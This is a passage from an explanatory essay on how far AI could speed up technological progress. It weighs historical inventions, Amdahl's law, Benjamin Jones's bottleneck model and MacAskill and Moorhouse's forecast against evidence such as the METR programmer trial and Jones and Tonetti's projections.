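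In the 1490s, Leonardo da Vinci drew chains similar to those later used on bicycles, but makers long lacked a cheap way to produce hundreds of small steel parts that fitted together closely. Hans Renold patented a much better chain in Manchester in 1880, and John Kemp Starley's chain-driven Rover of 1885 already looked like a modern bicycle.

A lack of buyers delayed the air-filled tyre. Robert Thomson, a Scottish engineer, patented it for carriages in 1845, but it was expensive and few people wanted it. John Boyd Dunlop invented it again in 1888, when thousands of cyclists were riding on solid rubber, and it sold quickly.

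Both tyres depended on an experimental discovery. Natural rubber melts in summer and cracks in winter. In 1839, after years of trying different ingredients, Charles Goodyear found that heating it with sulphur solved the problem. Chemists did not understand the structure of rubber until the 1920s, so even a brilliant designer in 1830 could not have calculated Goodyear's recipe.

An AI in 1750 might have suggested Drais's machine, and a carpenter could have tested it in an afternoon. The same carpenter could not have made the Rover's chain, even with a description of the bicycle. An AI could also have worked out better ways to make steel parts, but people would then have had to build and test the machines to make them. The bicycle therefore supports the view that thinking alone can find some neglected designs, but it gives less support to the view that a good idea is enough to produce a whole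 modern product.

### How many designs are still waiting

Some useful designs went unnoticed long after people knew enough to find them, as did the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome in medicine. Historians can't tell from these cases how many remain, because they can list only the designs that somebody eventually found.

There is also evidence that inventors often use new opportunities quickly. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, often within a few years. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. If several people find a design almost as soon as its parts become available, an AI that found it first would have saved only a little time. But the list has the opposite bias, since it contains only designs easy enough for at least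 two people to find. It doesn't show how quickly people find designs that require knowledge from several distant fields.

An AI that knows all those fields should be better at finding the second kind. It could use a design at once only if existing factories could make it from existing materials. Other designs would be like the Rover in 1750, correct on paper but impossible to produce without several more inventions.

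### The tests that nobody counted

None of these figures gives the share of future technology that AI could produce without new data. An invention can rest entirely on old science and still need years of measurements. Hindsight's teams stopped tracking a new idea once it was first shown to work, so most later testing added no events to their count. They did include some measurements of materials that a design required, but only as part of developing something new. Most of the F-22's 40,000 hours in wind tunnels would have added no events. In TRACES, a clinical trial of an oral contraceptive could count as one event at most, even if it took years.

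The Polaris A-1, the first American ballistic missile launched from a submarine, shows the difference. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering says its developers used surprisingly little new technology, partly because their schedule was tight. They adapted pre-1945 methods of launching torpedoes and protected the missile from shocks with equipment derived from the gear that stops aircraft on carriers. By the standard of either study, Polaris needed hardly any new science. But several early test missiles failed in 1958 and 1959, and the engineers had to find out why before they could put Polaris into service.

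The most relevant evidence in Hindsight is when each event happened relative to the start of the system's full development. This result has received much less attention than the 0.3%. About 41% of the events for the Lance missile and about 60% of those for the second Minuteman came after full development began. Each of these later events included a demonstration that nobody had made when full development began, so each involved new data in this sense.

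Developers often failed to foresee this need. Before work began on Lance, the C-141 transport aircraft and the Bullpup missile, the department received assurances that all the necessary knowledge was available, but Hindsight's charts showed that it was not. According to the final report, engineers had extrapolated from their experience with earlier systems, sometimes too optimistically. Better simulation could have exposed some of these mistakes sooner, but an AI that extrapolated from the same experience might have made other mistakes.

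The figures of 41% and 60% cover only two missiles and depend on when development officially began, so they are not a general estimate of how much new data engineering needs. Two naval mines, the Mark 56 and Mark 57, had no such late surge of events, because their developers had first spent several years building and testing trial versions. Across the systems studied, projects without this preparation typically began full development with about three times as many unsolved problems. The mines still needed the tests, but their developers had done more of them before the official start.

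## Calculating how much faster a field could go

A step that nobody can shorten, such as a long test, limits how much faster a whole project can go. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If part of a program has to run one step at a time, extra processors shorten only the rest. The same arithmetic applies to research:

speed-up = 1 / (e + (1 − e)/k)

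Here e is the share of the time that nobody can shorten, and k is how many times faster everything else becomes. The overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/e, however large k is.

Suppose a project takes ten years, and the researchers spend one of them waiting for an experiment. If AI did all the other work instantly, the project would take one year, a tenfold speed-up. If the researchers spend six of the ten years waiting, AI could speed up the project at most 1.7 times. An AI that does the other work ten times as fast already speeds up this second project 1.6 times, so an AI that does it a thousand times as fast adds very little. A typical new drug takes 16 years, including 10.5 for human trials and review, so the limit is a 1.5-fold speed-up.

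### Jones's model of a research budget

Amdahl's law covers time but not money. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how a laboratory would spend a fixed budget as AI improves. He starts from Amodei's question about what limits the returns to intelligence, and divides research into tasks that people or machines can do. His machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The speed-up depends on the share of tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and a number called θ (theta), which sets how much a weak task holds back the rest:

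rate of progress ∝ (average of rᶿ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of each task, and θ determines the kind of average. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises one task's output to a million.

| θ | Kind of average | Combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | about 500,000 |
| 0 | Geometric | 1,000 |
| −1 | Harmonic | about 2 |
| −∞ | Lowest value only | 1 |

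Amdahl's law uses a harmonic average, so it corresponds to θ = −1, the value Jones uses in most of his examples. About a third of research spending appears to go on things other than labour, according to American and international figures. If the machines in that third became infinitely productive while people kept their present tasks, progress would be only 1/(2/3)², or 2.25, times as fast. But much of the money pays for buildings, materials and instruments, which a more intelligent AI does not replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, progress would be at most 1.44 times as fast.

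Progress can go much faster if AI also takes over people's tasks. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of those tasks would allow a fourfold speed-up, automating about half would allow a tenfold one, and automating 90% would allow a 225-fold one. So in this model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how good it is at a few of them. The 225-fold figure assumes that even telescopes and accelerators are infinitely productive, so a real field that depends on them would gain less.

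The evidence for θ is indirect. In 2019 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found that it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But they estimated θ from how results varied with the people on a team, and nobody knows whether better machines have the same effect.

Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. This is good evidence that faster calculation alone does little for a field, but weaker evidence about an AI that can also choose the question and interpret the answer.

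### Two fields with different needs for experiments

Let e be the share of a field's spending that goes to work AI cannot improve. If θ is −1, Jones's limit on the speed-up is 1/e². The table compares two imaginary fields, one where e is 10% and one where it is 60%. For Amdahl's law, the same percentages are shares of time.

| Improvement in the work AI can reach | Field with 10% beyond reach | Field with 60% beyond reach |
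|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, Amdahl | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Tenfold, Jones | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Hundredfold, Amdahl | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| Hundredfold, Jones | 28 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited, Amdahl | 10 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited, Jones | 100 | 2.8 |

Jones suggests that pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, while drug development and particle physics need many experiments. The percentages in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured them for these fields.

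Jones's limits are higher than Amdahl's because the laboratory can spend the money AI saves on more experiments. Suppose the second field spends $60 million of its $100 million budget on experiments. If AI does everything else for almost nothing, the field can spend the full $100 million on experiments and run 1.7 times as many. This multiplies Amdahl's limit of 1.7 by another 1.7, which gives 2.8 (1.67 × 1.67 before rounding).

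The extra money helps only if the experiments can run side by side. A laboratory could test 100 alloys at once instead of 60, but testing how an alloy behaves after two years in a hot engine still takes two years, however many samples the laboratory buys. When each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, Amdahl's limit gives a better estimate of the speedup.

The choice of θ matters much more for the first field. With θ at −2, where bottlenecks are more severe, Jones's limits are 32 for the first field and 2.2 for the second. With θ at −½, they are 1,000 and 4.6. A forecast for a field that needs few experiments could therefore be wrong by a factor of 30, while a field that needs many stays fairly slow throughout this range.

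All of these limits treat e as fixed, but a better planner may need fewer experiments. Boeing's engineers, for example, tested far fewer wings per airliner as their calculations improved. If AI let researchers in the second field learn as much from one experiment as they now learn from five, Amdahl's limit would rise from 1.7 to 8.3 and Jones's from 2.8 to 14. This field's speedup depends more on how much further AI can reduce the need for experiments than on how fast AI thinks.

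### The argument for a century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, expect a much larger speed-up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI systems together match the research effort of all human scientists.

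Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort available from AI was growing at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability was becoming ten times cheaper each year and the supply of chips for running models was growing 2.5-fold. In their conservative scenario, once AI matches human researchers, growth slows to fivefold a year, which still increases AI research effort ten-million-fold over the decade.

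To turn research effort into progress, they use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α · S^0.75 · A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, and the power of −2.4 allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If S grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century. They calculate what it would take to fit that century into a decade:

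1. To make progress ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, it then has to grow by 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade.
3. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 620-fold.

If research effort grows steadily, without the initial jump, it has to double every year, which is about a 1,000-fold increase over ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse then multiply this by ten to allow for the slowdown from experiments, equipment and physical labour. The resulting 10,000-fold increase is only a thousandth of the increase in their conservative scenario.

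### Whether a factor of ten is enough

The factor of ten comes from splitting research effort into thinking, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

If P stays constant, C has to rise about 9,800-fold to produce a 620-fold rise in S, so the allowance roughly fits the formula. But this formula corresponds to θ = 0 in Jones's model. Under that assumption, a laboratory can make up for any shortage of experiments with enough thinking, so the speed-up has no limit.

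With θ at −1, if AI can't do the physical work that takes 30% of spending, Jones's limit on research output is 1/0.3², or about 11-fold, far below 620. To make up the difference, the world would have to spend about 56 times as much on research. Research now takes roughly 3% of the economy, so that would be more than the entire economy produces today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the economy to grow very fast, because AI would also run robots and factories that build more robots and factories. In one of their examples, an automated factory takes two years to build another, and three quarters of the factories are always building new ones, so the number of factories grows about 16-fold in ten years. They think much faster growth is possible, with output doubling in months. The case for a century of progress in a decade therefore depends on rapid construction as well as on AI doing more thinking,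 unless θ is much closer to zero than Jones estimates.

More factories would not shorten experiments that have to run in sequence. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this limit in a footnote, using a formula in which extra researchers run out of useful work to do in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that the case "no longer seems clear" on this formula. A 10,000-fold increase, the total they treat as sufficient elsewhere, would make progress only about eight times as fast.

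Their best reply is that AI would plan experiments far better than people do. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on planning them and analysing the data. Better planning would probably prevent a lot of wasted work, such as A-Lab's failed recipes or the ten months the Nottingham team spent on diamond. It would help much less in a trial that has to follow patients for years to see whether a drug is safe.

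### Whether fast fields can carry the average

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect slower gains in high-energy particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. They argue that this need not hold back overall progress, which is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress at all, they say, a century's worth of progress could still come from mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and fields that rely on simulation, such as computational biology.

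Jones disagrees about how the average works. He expects bottlenecks between sectors of the economy as well as within each research project, and calls the combination a "double bottleneck". If one of two equally important sectors becomes 100 times as productive and the other doesn't change, the ordinary average of their productivity rises about 50-fold, but the harmonic average only doubles.

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained that when an industry becomes much more productive, its products become cheap and people usually spend a smaller share of their income on them. Further improvements in that industry then matter less to the economy. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of the country's output, even though farms have become far more productive. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that a sector can shrink this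 way, so one can't simply add up average rates of progress over time.

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, and his colleague Christopher Tonetti estimate the size of the effect. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy:

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

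Here σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can stand in for another. A σ of 0.5 is the same as a θ of −1. The paper uses a σ of 0.3, and the lower value makes bottlenecks worse. At that value, unlimited productivity in software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy, would raise total output by less than 1%. Unlimited productivity in all thinking work that someone could do at a computer, about a third of the economy, would raise it by 19% (the paper gives 18%).

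These figures assume that the people and equipment freed by automation stay idle. If they all moved to the rest of the economy and were equally productive there, the gain from automating a third of the economy would be about 78%. But a century of progress at the usual rate is a 250% gain. With the same σ, matching that would require unlimited productivity in about 58% of the economy if all the freed people and equipment could move, and in about 95% if none could.

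This is strong evidence against the claim that fast progress in a few fields could raise the average enough by itself, because MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula measures technology by the productivity of the whole economy. Their conclusion requires progress across most of the economy, including the parts that depend on physical work.

They also care about fast fields for a reason that does not depend on the average. Their main concern is that society will have too little time to respond to inventions such as new weapons, and a few fast fields would be enough to cause this. Charles Jones makes a similar point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He thinks growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links, but a criminal could do great damage by using AI to break just one, for example by hacking the financial system.

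### Speed-ups measured so far

AI has already made some individual tasks far faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold predicted as many protein structures in one year as experimenters would have measured in 80 years, though experiments also reveal details that AlphaFold leaves out.

Drug development has sped up much less. Coveney and Highfield estimate that AI sometimes saves a year, which would make a 16-year project only 1.07 times as fast. Insilico's drug for lung scarring reached its first human trial about 2.2 times as fast as usual, but if the trials and review take the usual time, the whole project will be only 1.2 times as fast. These are comparisons with typical projects rather than controlled experiments, so some of the difference may not be due to AI.

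Researchers have measured AI's effect on speed more carefully in software. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. In February 2026 METR reported that programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error still included no effect. Many participants had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so METR considers the new result weak evidence and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

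Benjamin Jones proposes using AI benchmarks, such as PaperBench, to measure the quantities in his model. PaperBench divides the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best system completed 21% of them in 2025, and newer models can probably do more. A replication benchmark cannot show whether an AI would choose a good question, because researchers have already chosen the question in each paper. Researchers could also estimate θ by improving the work on some tasks and measuring how much the whole project benefits.

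Evidence from much older forms of automation also supports Benjamin Jones's view that the range of tasks matters most. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had improved as they did but never taken over any new tasks. With the most severe bottlenecks they consider, the figure is 57%. But they asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

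### What economists and AI researchers expect

Jones and Tonetti use these historical estimates to project two futures. In the first, machines throughout the economy keep improving at their past average rate, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then speeds up slowly, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the present trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks can only be done by people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result mainly shows how sensitive the model is to the rate at which machines improve.

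The figures come from a March 2026 draft and, according to the draft, may change. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) report in *AI in Science* that an earlier draft projected income 19% above trend after 40 years. Both projections assume that research spending produces ideas directly, with no experiments that take a fixed time, so they may be too optimistic about fields where experiments have to run in sequence.

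Agrawal and colleagues expect scientists' judgement to remain essential for about the next ten years, especially where data are scarce. They divide research into asking questions, having ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and argue that slow progress at any stage can hold back the rest. They would consider even a doubling of economic growth, from 2% to 4% a year, transformational. They contrast the earlier views of the economist Daron Acemoglu and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.55% in total over ten years, but he left out any effect on science because he thought large advances there were unlikely in that time. Hassabis has said AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks.

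In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists consider a serious limit on growth. They can also be talking about different things. Hassabis's forecast, for example, was about designing a drug. Even if that took only weeks, patients might not get the drug much sooner.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of then, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The medians were the same in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, all conducted before the AI proofs of 2026. Most respondents evidently expected a delay between very capable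 AI and very fast technological progress, though these questions did not cover what would cause it.
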